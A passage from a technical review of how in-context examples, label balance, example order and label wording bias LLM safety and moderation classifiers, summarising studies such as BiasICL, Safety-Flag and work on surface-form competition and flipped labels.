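GlobalE favors an even split of predicted labels, which makes sense if the items are themselves about evenly split. That may well be true of items that a model writes in imitation of a balanced set of examples, but it isn't true of the real posts that a moderation system sees. A developer who replaced the generated items with a sample of real posts would choose the order that flags closest to half of them. At 2.5% prevalence, a perfect classifier would have a GlobalE of only 0.17.

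### Order in newer models

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 are obsolete, and newer models are less sensitive to the order of examples, but it still affects them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, from half a billion parameters up to Gemma 3 27B, plus OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. They drew ten sets of examples per task and tried each set in ten orders. The classification prompts had two examples per class, so the labels were always balanced and only their order and the choice of examples varied. The tasks covered news topics, locations, exam questions and mathematics, but not safety.

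Reordering the examples changed accuracy almost as much as swapping them for other examples, with average standard deviations of about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points respectively. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. That gap is far smaller than the 39-point range in GPT-3, but larger than many of the differences between prompts in the moderation studies.

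The averages hide some much larger effects:

| Model | Task | Standard deviation from reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | DBPedia (14 topics) | 6.1 points |
| GPT-5 nano | News locations | 0.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | DBPedia | 0.5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU (exam questions) | 5.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DBPedia | 8.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AG News | 1.0 points |

No model in this table is stable on every task, so a developer can't infer from one task that order won't matter on another. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% on DBPedia over random orders, while the order that did best on a separate labelled set scored 63.7%. About 250 labelled items were enough to pick a good order. But when Li and colleagues used the best order for one set of mathematics problems on another set, it did no better than a random order.

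The study has no zero-shot results, so it can't show whether a bad order is worse than no examples. It also did not test the full-size commercial models of its time, and its test of GPT-5 nano is already a year old.

### Label balance in newer models

Majority-label bias has survived in newer models too. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two medical tasks: deciding whether a skin lesion is malignant and whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. They kept the number of examples constant and raised the share of positive ones. The models' own share of positive answers rose with it, in a nearly straight line. (Claude declined to answer so many of the X-ray questions that the researchers left out its results there.)

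Balancing the labels overall did not remove the effect. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues made malignant lesions more common among the examples of one skin tone than the other. The models then predicted malignancy more often for new patients with that skin tone, by up to about 30 percentage points. The corresponding effect for men's and women's X-rays was closer to 10 points, perhaps because the models recognised skin tone much more reliably than sex.

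Something similar could plausibly happen in moderation. Suppose half of the examples in a prompt are hateful posts that all mention a religion, and the other half are harmless posts about cooking and football. The labels are balanced, but every example that mentions a religion is a violation, so a model might learn to flag ordinary posts about religion.

Other tests suggest that the bias varies greatly between models. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) repeated the four-example film-review test and found that the majority label had less influence on larger models and on those trained to follow instructions. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) used multiple-choice questions on computer science and rearranged the options so that the same letter was correct in all five examples. This changed small models' accuracy considerably, and the effect persisted in larger models.

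*ABCD* (2026) used nonsense questions with four options, on which no model should score much above 25%. OpenAI's gpt-oss described the pattern of answers in the examples in its written reasoning and used it to answer. Qwen3-8B also used the pattern but didn't mention it, while Gemma 3 27B barely used it. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't necessarily protect a model from label bias, since the model may treat an accidental pattern as a clue. The effect is probably smaller on real posts, because nonsense questions give a model nothing else to base its answer on.

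Following the label mix may also not always be a mistake. If the examples were a random sample of the content being moderated, their mix would show roughly how common violations are, and a sensible classifier would use that information. Xu and colleagues accordingly advise developers to match the label mix to the data the model will see. In moderation, though, almost nobody samples examples this way. At 2.5% prevalence, a matching prompt would have one harmful example for every 39 safe ones. A prompt with equal numbers implies prior log-odds of zero, where the true value is about −3.7, and one with nine harmful examples for every safe one implies +2.2. No study here shows a model fully adopting the prior implied by such a prompt, but any shift in that direction means more false alarms.

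### A judge of video answers

The most detailed recent experiment on label balance also concerns a yes/no verdict, though not a safety verdict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) studied a language model used as a judge of another model's answers to questions about short videos. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted it ("Yes") or rejected it ("No"), depending on which word had the higher probability.

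The researchers tested the judge on the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, changing only the four examples in its prompt. One set of examples had one "Yes" label and three "No" labels, two sets had two of each, and one set had three "Yes" and one "No". Two people marked the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled the 58 cases where they disagreed.

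| Dataset | "Yes" : "No" in the examples | Accepted by the judge | Accepted by humans | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 : 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 : 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 : 3 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
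| MSVD-QA | 2 : 2 (first set) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 : 2 (second set) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 : 1 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

With mostly "Yes" examples, the judge accepted 86% of the NExT-QA answers, almost 30 points more than the human markers did. Humans had rejected 87 of the 200 answers, and the judge accepted 66 of those, or 76%. With mostly "No" examples, it accepted 38% of the answers humans had rejected. Even then, its overall acceptance rate did not fall below the human rate on either dataset.

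The mostly "Yes" examples replaced false rejects with false accepts and left the total number of errors about the same, so the total alone would have hidden the problem. On NExT-QA, the judge made 73 errors with mostly "Yes" examples, and 82 and 69 with the two balanced sets. On MSVD-QA, it made 65 errors with mostly "Yes" examples, and 74 and 59 with the balanced sets. In a guardrail where "Yes" means "safe", the same change would let through twice as many harmful items while accuracy barely changed.

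### Why the effect went only one way

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to language-model judges' existing tendency to be lenient. Examples labelled mostly "Yes" add to this leniency and turn many borderline rejections into acceptances. Examples labelled mostly "No" first have to offset it, which uses up their effect.

The numbers don't support this very well. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did on NExT-QA, the dataset with the larger jump, so it wasn't lenient there. With no examples, it accepted 55% of the answers in the full NExT-QA test and 78% in MSVD-QA, and only the second figure suggests leniency.

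If the examples add a constant to the log-odds of "Yes", as in the split into evidence and bias, Ahmad and colleagues' explanation also requires that the judge accepted most answers by a wide margin and rejected many by a narrow one. A push towards "Yes" flips the verdicts on answers just below the cut-off, and an equal push towards "No" flips those just above it. If a judge leans towards "Yes" and its log-odds form a single hump, more answers lie just above the cut-off than just below, so the push towards "No" should flip *more* verdicts. The judge's margins may have been as the explanation requires, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't record the log-odds, and they present their explanation as an interpretation.

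Recency bias could also explain the asymmetry. If both skewed sets happened to end with "Yes", recency would have reinforced the majority label in the mostly-"Yes" set and worked against it in the mostly-"No" set. The paper doesn't report the order of the labels within each set. The researchers kept each set's order the same across datasets, but this doesn't rule out recency bias, because the sets could still differ from each other in order.

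The study also used only one skewed set in each direction, and the mostly-"Yes" set contained a different mix of questions. It had one question about causes and two about the timing of events, whereas the other sets had two about causes and one about timing. Every set had one question asking for a description. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that this matters, because the answers were fixed, so the change can't have come from better or worse answers, and because acceptance differed by only about 9 points between question types, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points. The second argument is weaker than it looks, since the 9-point difference is between the types of question the judge had to mark, not the types shown in the examples.

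Their third argument is that prompts whose only example was a "Yes" led to 5 points more acceptance on NExT-QA and 7 points more on MSVD-QA than prompts whose only example was a "No". But each group had just two prompts, and on NExT-QA one of the "Yes" prompts scored slightly below one of the "No" prompts. This comparison also used the full test, in which both the judge and the model that wrote the answers received the examples.

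The positive correlation between the share of "Yes" examples and the acceptance rate also depends entirely on the mostly-"Yes" set. It is 0.76 on NExT-QA and 0.79 on MSVD-QA, but −0.99 and −0.06 without that set. This sudden jump looks very different from Xu and colleagues' nearly straight lines. The model, the task and the number of examples all differ, so either pattern could be more typical.

In the same study, the researchers also drew five single-example prompts at random and ran each over the full test. Acceptance ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% on NExT-QA and from 65.0% to 78.7% on MSVD-QA. On NExT-QA, their first draw beat the prompt without examples by 16 points, but the average over all five was only 6 points better, which is not statistically significant. On MSVD-QA, the average was about 3 points lower than without examples. A team that had tried only the first example on NExT-QA would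 have reported a large improvement that was mostly luck. Several of the moderation studies described earlier found effects smaller than the spread between these prompts, and a single random draw of examples could account for some of them.

### Safety judges that already lean

None of these experiments varied the label mix in a safety prompt, so any conclusion about guardrails is an inference. If Ahmad and colleagues are right about the asymmetry, which label mix is dangerous depends on whether the model flags too much or too little before it sees any examples. A model that already flags too much would flag far more with mostly harmful examples, while mostly safe examples would at first do little to restrain it. A model that is too permissive would miss more harmful content with mostly safe examples.

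Some models lean towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe". On Reddit, GPT-4o without examples missed more than half of the comments that moderators had removed. Majumdar and colleagues found that on Bluesky, models given only short label descriptions flagged many more posts than the human reviewers did, and that detailed rules brought the models closer to the human rate. The prompts with examples also relied on the short descriptions, so they gave mostly harmful examples to models that already leaned towards "unsafe". This combination should damage the models' judgments most.

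But a model's initial lean does not reliably predict how examples will affect it. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) tested how GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted students into types from their conversations with a chatbot. On one pair of types, examples made both models lean further towards the answer they already favoured. GPT-4o then correctly identified 112 of 114 students of one type and none of the 39 of the other. On another pair, the examples reversed GPT-4o's lean. The study does not report the label mix of its examples, so the reason is unclear. A developer would have to measure false alarms and misses with and without examples to know whether they had strengthened or reversed a model's lean.

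Plain accuracy is a poor score for such a test if the test data have the same skew as the examples. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026), where models judge whether steps of reasoning are correct, between 66% and 95% of the examples were correct steps, and so were most of the test items. The study therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps rejected. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the mix of labels.

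The surplus of harmful examples, which may explain some of the extra flagging on Bluesky, varied by model. Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 apparently received all 90 harmful examples and 10 safe ones in one prompt. The open-weight models received 40 harmful and 10 safe examples in the call about sexual content, 20 and 10 for graphic content, and 30 and 10 for hostile content. The ratio for hostile content, 3:1, is the same one that caused the jump in the video judge. But no single harm label had more examples than the safe label, so the imbalance would appear only if a model grouped the nine harm labels together as "unsafe". Despite the 90:10 mix, Gemini 3.5 hardly flagged more with prototypes than with the full policy. The mix also can't explain why similar examples caused twice as many false alarms as prototypes, because both methods used the same number of examples per label.

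It is also unclear how the video judge's result applies to safety, because "Yes" can mean different things. For that judge it meant that an answer was acceptable, but in many safety prompts it means that a post breaks the rules. The experiment can't separate a bias towards accepting things from a bias towards the word "Yes". If the bias is towards the word, a guardrail that asks "Does this violate the policy?" would tend to flag too much, and one that asks "Is this safe?" would tend to flag too little.

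## The words and letters that stand for the verdict

A model can favour one label word over another even when its prompt contains no examples. *Common-token bias* is the tendency to prefer label words that were frequent in the training text. Zhao and colleagues measured it in GPT-3 on DBPedia, the dataset of 14 equally common topics. Without examples, the model chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a topic had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the topic's name is in ordinary text. When GPT-3 completed factual statements, it often gave a common name such as "America" where the right answer was a rare one.

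A correlation of 0.67 means word frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation, and 14 names are a small sample. But the link is plausible, because a word that appeared often in training tends to start with a higher probability, including after "Verdict:". "Safe" is much more common than "unsafe", so a prompt with those two labels might miss more harmful posts than one with "Yes" and "No". This is a guess, since Zhao and colleagues didn't test safety labels.

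Common-token bias is part of the bias term when the log-odds are split into evidence and bias. It is present with or without examples, so it can't by itself explain why adding examples makes the verdicts worse. But because it favors one verdict, it can add to majority-label bias or partly cancel it.

### One meaning, several wordings

Comparing two label words also ignores everything else the model might have written. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model is likely to put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't an option. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score higher.

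In *surface-form competition*, different wordings of the same answer share a fixed amount of probability, but the classifier counts only one of them. GPT-3 correctly picked "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but when Holtzman and colleagues changed the option "USA" to "U.S. of A.", it picked "Canada".

Here is an invented case from moderation, where the label words are "safe" and "unsafe":

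| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| safe | 0.30 |
| unsafe | 0.20 |
| harmful | 0.15 |
| toxic | 0.10 |
| all other words | 0.25 |

The probabilities of the three words for harmful content add up to 0.45, against 0.30 for "safe". But the code compares only "safe" (0.30) with "unsafe" (0.20), so it lets the comment through. Many words can describe harmful content ("abusive", "hateful", "offensive"), so in moderation this kind of competition would probably cause more misses than false alarms.

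The remaining 0.25 of the probability might instead include "fine", "harmless" and "okay", and if those words held more than 0.15, the harmless meaning would lead. Adding up the probabilities of all the synonyms would show which meaning leads, but a complete list of synonyms is rarely available. Granite Guardian adds up different spellings, which is only a small part of what is needed.

The remedy that Holtzman and colleagues propose needs no list. It divides the probability of each label by the probability the same label has when the item is missing:

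score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | task prompt alone)

Here *y* is a label and *x* is the full prompt, including the item. The "task prompt alone" was usually just the last words of the prompt, such as "the answer is:". The score is called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it measures how much more likely the item makes the label. In the invented case, suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.05 and "safe" 0.20 when the prompt contains no comment. Then "unsafe" scores 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and "safe" scores 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, so the code flags the comment.

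Holtzman and colleagues compared the PMI score with several other scoring rules on 16 sets of questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 without examples. PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3:

| Task | Most probable answer | Best PMI score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 58.0% |
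| TREC (6 types of question) | 47.2% | 58.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| AGNews (4 news topics) | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 63.3% |

The large gain was on OpenBookQA, where the answers are phrases that could be worded in many ways. BoolQ is closest to a moderation verdict, because every answer is "yes" or "no". PMI made little difference on BoolQ, though it lowered the smallest GPT-3's accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5%. Only the largest GPT-3 with PMI did better than a program that always gives the more common answer. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions.

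To show that competition caused the low scores, they reversed one dataset, COPA, which asks, for example, whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the ordinary version, the model reads "The bar closed because" and the code compares the probabilities of the two endings. In the reversed version, the model reads either "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the code compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each. Both options are now scored on the same words, so their wordings no longer compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" greatly lowered the probability of that ending in the ordinary version but had almost no effect in the reversed one.

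Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason the ordinary method did poorly, but their accuracy figures support this less clearly. Across eight model sizes, reversing the questions raised the ordinary method's accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, and it lowered the largest GPT-3's from 85.2% to 83.6%. Using PMI on the original questions raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat, but the experiment does not rule out that PMI works mainly for another reason.

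With two fixed labels, there is an obvious candidate. Taking logarithms of the PMI scores gives

new log-odds = old log-odds − log-odds from the task prompt alone

The last term is the same for every item, so PMI subtracts a constant. That is what removing common-token bias requires, but PMI never counts the probability on "harmful" or "toxic". A gain from PMI in a safety prompt would therefore show that a constant correction helped, as other calibration methods also can, and not that synonyms had been the problem. Such corrections also depend on what text replaces the missing item. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* found that on tweets labelled for hate speech, random English words did not remove the bias of the model GPT-J, and even "N/A" introduced some bias.

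 Random words drawn from the tweets themselves worked much better in the same 2023 paper.

### Why examples mostly end the competition

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can affect an answer at all. Only the probability outside the label words could belong to synonyms. In the worst case, all of it belongs to synonyms of the label in second place. If that still isn't enough to overtake the leader, competition can't have changed the verdict:

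1 − (total probability of the labels) < P(top label) − P(second label)

In the invented case with "safe" and "unsafe", the two labels have a combined probability of 0.50. The remaining 0.50 is larger than the gap of 0.10 between them, so competition could have decided the verdict. In the earlier case, "Yes" got 0.52, "No" got 0.44 and all other tokens shared 0.04. The gap is 0.08, and even if the whole 0.04 meant "no", "Yes" would still win by 0.52 to 0.48. So even a close verdict can be unaffected by competition if the labels have nearly all the probability.

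The researchers then checked how often real answers met this condition. They gave six models multiple-choice questions with up to eight worked examples. These are their results on the MMLU exam questions when the prompt listed the four options as A to D and the model answered with a letter:

| Model | Answers that competition could not have changed: no examples → 1 example | Accuracy: no examples → 1 example |
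|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 4% → 78% | 26% → 27% |
| GPT-3 curie | 0% → 79% | 23% → 26% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 1% → 88% | 36% → 41% |
| GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta | 21% → 94% | 40% → 40% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 99% → 98% | 54% → 54% |
| GPT-3 text-davinci-003 | 100% → 100% | 64% → 65% |

For the first four models, one example ruled out competition on most questions. The last two, the strongest of the six, put almost all their probability on the four letters even without examples. Accuracy barely moved in either group. If competition had been causing many of the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy by more than the zero to five points observed.

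The prompt does have to name the options. When it gave the question without them, competition remained possible for at least 80% of answers in every model, even after eight examples. Most moderation prompts name their labels, with an instruction such as "answer Yes or No".

Accuracy can drop sharply even as a model puts more probability on the labels. On CommonsenseQA with one example, OPT 30B answered 57% of questions correctly when the prompt didn't list the answer options, although it gave those options less than 2% of the probability. When the prompt listed lettered options, the model gave the letters 97% of the probability, but its accuracy was 18%, slightly below chance. Matching each answer to an arbitrary letter was apparently too hard for this model.

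PMI scoring can also make stronger models less accurate. It helped when the prompt didn't show the options, but with lettered options and no examples, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 64% to 54% and FLAN-T5's from 54% to 37%. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise against it for models trained to follow instructions.

Each of these questions had its own set of answers, whereas a guardrail uses the same two labels for every item. The researchers note that examples may have a larger effect when the labels are fixed. This seems likely, since every example in a safety prompt shows the model one of the two labels it has to choose between.

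Surface-form competition thus mainly explains weak results *without* examples. It may partly explain why Claude 3 Haiku did so badly at spotting implicit hate speech until it saw two labelled texts. It is a poor explanation for why examples make a model worse, because examples shift probability from synonyms to the label words.

One exception is conceivable. Suppose a model is biased toward judging comments harmful but splits the probability of that verdict among "unsafe", "toxic" and "offensive". Without examples, "safe" often wins, which hides the bias. Examples would concentrate the probability on "unsafe" and cause many false alarms. This could happen only in a model that ignores the label words in its instructions, so it is unlikely to explain the extra flagging by current models on Bluesky.

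### Exchanging two letters

The most direct tests of label words in safety prompts come from two 2026 studies. These tests used no labelled examples, so they show the effect of the labels alone.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) put seven public safety datasets into a single format, with about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful. The prompt offered two options, (A) to flag the content and (B) not to flag it. Six open-weight general-purpose models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, made very different kinds of error. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

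For four of the models and three of the datasets, Hu then exchanged the letters, so that (A) meant "do not flag" and (B) meant "flag". A separate test kept the letters and reworded the instructions. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, along with truly unsafe ones. Ethics contains descriptions of right and wrong actions, and WildGuard contains requests to a chatbot, some of them disguised to get past its safeguards. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate and then the miss rate:

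| Model | Dataset | Original prompt | Letters exchanged | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ethics | 100% / 0% | 42% / 17% | 93% / 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 36% / 12% | 45% / 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XSTest | 21% / 0% | 16% / 3% | 24% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ethics | 12% / 47% | 20% / 25% | 12% / 51% |
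| Qwen2.5 7B | WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 6% / 33% | 13% / 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | XSTest | 34% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 35% / 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% | 30% / 7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | XSTest | 9% / 16% | 5% / 25% | 14% / 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% | 17% / 24% |

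On XSTest, swapping the two letters that stood for the verdicts cut Llama's false alarm rate from 97% to 33% and raised its accuracy from about 52% to 82%. In four cases, the swap changed which type of error was more common. Gemma went from mostly false alarms to mostly misses on both Ethics and WildGuard, while OLMo did the opposite. On Ethics, OLMo went from missing four fifths of the wrong actions to flagging almost three quarters of the acceptable ones as wrong.

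Hu attributes the four reversals to answer-position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears. The exchange changed both the letter and the position of each option, so it can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for whatever comes first. Neither preference seems to be a fixed property of a model. The exchange made OLMo flag far more items on Ethics and WildGuard but slightly fewer on XSTest, so a single constant added to the log-odds of (A) doesn't fit OLMo's results.

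Changing the arrangement of the letters lowered Llama's false alarm rate on WildGuard from 68% to 36% and its miss rate from 21% to 12%, so Llama got better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. A change of threshold alone doesn't explain this result either, because it would have lowered one error rate and raised the other.

Rewording the instructions, with the letters unchanged, also cut Llama's false alarms on XSTest by about half. But the rewording reversed the direction of errors in only one case out of twelve, compared with four for exchanging the letters. All four models are small and date from around 2024, and Hu didn't repeat the exchange on newer or larger ones.

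This also complicates the study's comparison with guard models. Four guard models had average false-alarm rates between 4% and 19%, compared with 33% for the general-purpose models. But the guard models answered with words they learned in training, such as "safe" and "unsafe", while the general-purpose models answered with letters. Llama accounts for much of the difference, since the other five general-purpose models average about 23%. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with additional training in step-by-step reasoning, using the original letters, raised false alarms on only 17% of harmless items across all seven datasets. Some of the original model's apparent strictness may therefore come from how it picks a letter.

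These shifts are large enough that they could also confound experiments on in-context examples. If a study adds examples and changes the labels from words to letters at the same time, the label change alone could move the false-alarm rate by tens of points.

### "Unsafe" or "category 1"

Letters and numbers have no meaning of their own, but models have seen the word "unsafe" many times in training, much of it aimed at teaching them what to refuse. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training makes models less likely to apply a different definition of safety. The researchers, from the AI company Cohere and the University of Oxford, used 13 models as safety judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three guard models.

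Removing the policy from the prompt changed the judges' average accuracy by no more than two points, so they evidently had a similar policy already. Two other variants changed the policy instead. One counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even neutral information such as where to find help for self-harm. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%.

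The researchers then asked the judges to sort the same requests into categories 1 and 2, with the same rules but no mention of safety. When the policy changed, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have. Under the original policy, accuracy was about the same with either pair of labels.

Alloula and colleagues attribute this to a prior, meaning how likely each verdict is before the judge takes the policy into account. Training has strongly associated certain content with the word "unsafe", and a paragraph of policy is too little evidence to overcome that association. The content has no such association with "1", so the policy has more effect on the verdict.

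For example, suppose a charity runs a chatbot for people who use drugs, and its policy allows questions about doses. The word "unsafe" adds 2.0 to the log-odds of flagging such a question, and the policy subtracts 1.5. The result is +0.5, so the judge flags the question despite the policy. If "1" replaces "unsafe" and adds nothing, the log-odds are −1.5 and the judge doesn't flag the question.

A test with an absurd policy supports this explanation. The policy defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Using the usual safety labels, most judges were more than 95% accurate on texts about sports and other harmless topics. So the judges could apply a new meaning of "unsafe" when it didn't conflict with the old one. For harmful requests unrelated to sport, the correct answer under this policy was always "safe". Most judges gave that answer, but the Claude models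 and a few others got 15% to 45% of these requests wrong.

The two prompts differed in more than their labels, however. The safety prompt used the labels "YES-UNSAFE" and "NO-SAFE" and described content as high or low severity. The other prompt defined categories 1 and 2 topic by topic, and these clearer instructions may have produced some of the improvement. Other rewordings of the safety prompt had little effect on most judges' accuracy, which is some evidence against this, but they kept the same structure.

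Changing more verdicts is also not the same as getting more of them right. The researchers measured balanced accuracy under the two changed policies on five sets of data, which makes ten comparisons. The neutral categories did better in eight:

| Data | Changed policy | Safety labels | Categories 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Multilingual requests | Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% |
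| Multilingual requests with replies | Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Multilingual requests with replies | Any mention unsafe | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| English requests with new slang or events | Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| English requests with new slang or events | Any mention unsafe | 63.4% | 62.9% |

The neutral categories did better in the other four comparisons, by 2 to 7 points. The 49.4% in the fourth row is a serious failure, no better than guessing, and the paper doesn't explain it.

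### How much meaning a label should carry

*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) comes closest to directly testing this choice with labelled examples. The study used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to detect illicit promotion, which covers posts advertising things such as pornography or gambling. It compared three kinds of label: the natural words "benign" and "illicit", the same words with their meanings swapped, and arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1 or A and B.

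With fewer than 16 examples, the natural words worked best, and both alternatives did poorly. From 32 examples on, the natural words lost their advantage, and the other labels sometimes did slightly better. By then the model could even use "illicit" to mean "benign". When the task was to name the type of illicit content, the natural words worked much better with any number of examples. This is because a word such as "gambling" already describes the category, while the model has to learn what an arbitrary symbol means from the examples.

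A familiar label word therefore helps, even with few examples, when the policy agrees with what the model learned in training, but it hurts when the policy departs from that. Arbitrary labels make the model rely more on the prompt, but a typical few-shot prompt has too few examples to define these labels well. Arbitrary labels also make accidental effects more likely, such as a preference for the first option. On the same task, Mistral's F1 varied with the order of the examples, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points for eight examples and 0.6 points for 64. *Seeing the Unseen* doesn't report whether arbitrary labels increased this variation.

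A written policy can partly define the labels in place of examples, as it did for categories 1 and 2. Arbitrary labels are therefore more plausible for a guardrail with a detailed and unusual policy than for one that shows a handful of examples and little else. No experiment has yet tested the same policy and examples with both kinds of label.

Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that adapts more easily is also more vulnerable to incorrect information. In a prompt with examples, the model is therefore more likely to follow a mislabelled example when the label has little meaning of its own. When the label is "unsafe", the model's training may protect it from the developer's labelling mistakes, but can also prevent the developer from correcting the model's own mistakes.

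## Wrong, disputed and closely similar examples

Label balance, order and label words can distort a verdict even when every example is correct. In real moderation data, many examples are wrong because reviewers make mistakes, disagree with one another or applied rules that have since changed. How much this matters depends on how the model uses the examples. Wrong labels would matter less if it uses the texts and labels to identify the task but ignores which label goes with which text, as it might.

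### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether in-context examples need correct labels. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, and as many as 26 datasets, several of them about hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples, labelled either correctly or at random. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks. Randomly labelled examples usually still produced better scores than no examples.

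Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated news sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to output the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned the pairing of texts with labels in training, and that examples mainly show them the kind of text, the possible answers and the format.

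That result doesn't show that a few mislabelled examples would be harmless in a safety prompt, because random labels are a mild test. With two classes, half of them are right by chance, so they don't push the model towards the wrong answer. When every label was wrong, the classification score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fell by nearly 10 points. Some datasets were also exceptions to the average result, including a few hate speech datasets listed in the paper's appendix.

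### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran a harsher test in which they flipped a growing share of the example labels, changing "positive" to "negative" and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows fully flipped examples should score below 50%. The tasks included hate speech detection, and each prompt had 16 examples per class.

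Small models' accuracy changed little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% because it followed the examples' wrong answers on most items. The original GPT-3 fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but the versions trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance. The researchers infer that this training ties a model more closely to the usual meaning of its label words, which would fit the way safety judges keep using the usual meaning of "unsafe". But the training isn't a reliable protection, since text-davinci-002 also came from a family trained to follow instructions.

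Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute part of both papers. They repeated the random-label test on Llama 2 and Falcon models with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Besides accuracy, they recorded the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label, which can fall a long way before any verdict changes. On sentences from a white supremacist forum, random labels lowered this figure by 0.34 for the largest Llama 2, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct label by about 29%. The figure fell by 0.24 and 0.18 for the smaller Llama 2 models.

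They suggest several reasons why the earlier study found so little effect. It measured only accuracy and F1, used at most 16 examples and included just one model above 20 billion parameters. Some of its scores may also have been so close to chance that they could not fall much further.

Kossen and colleagues also tested models on private messages that none could have seen in training. The models had to guess which of two co-authors of the paper had written each message. Nearly all beat chance after reading labelled examples, so models can learn a pairing of inputs and labels from the prompt. With flipped labels, even small models shifted towards the new pairing, contrary to what Wei and colleagues reported. But they stayed less certain than with normal labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped helping.

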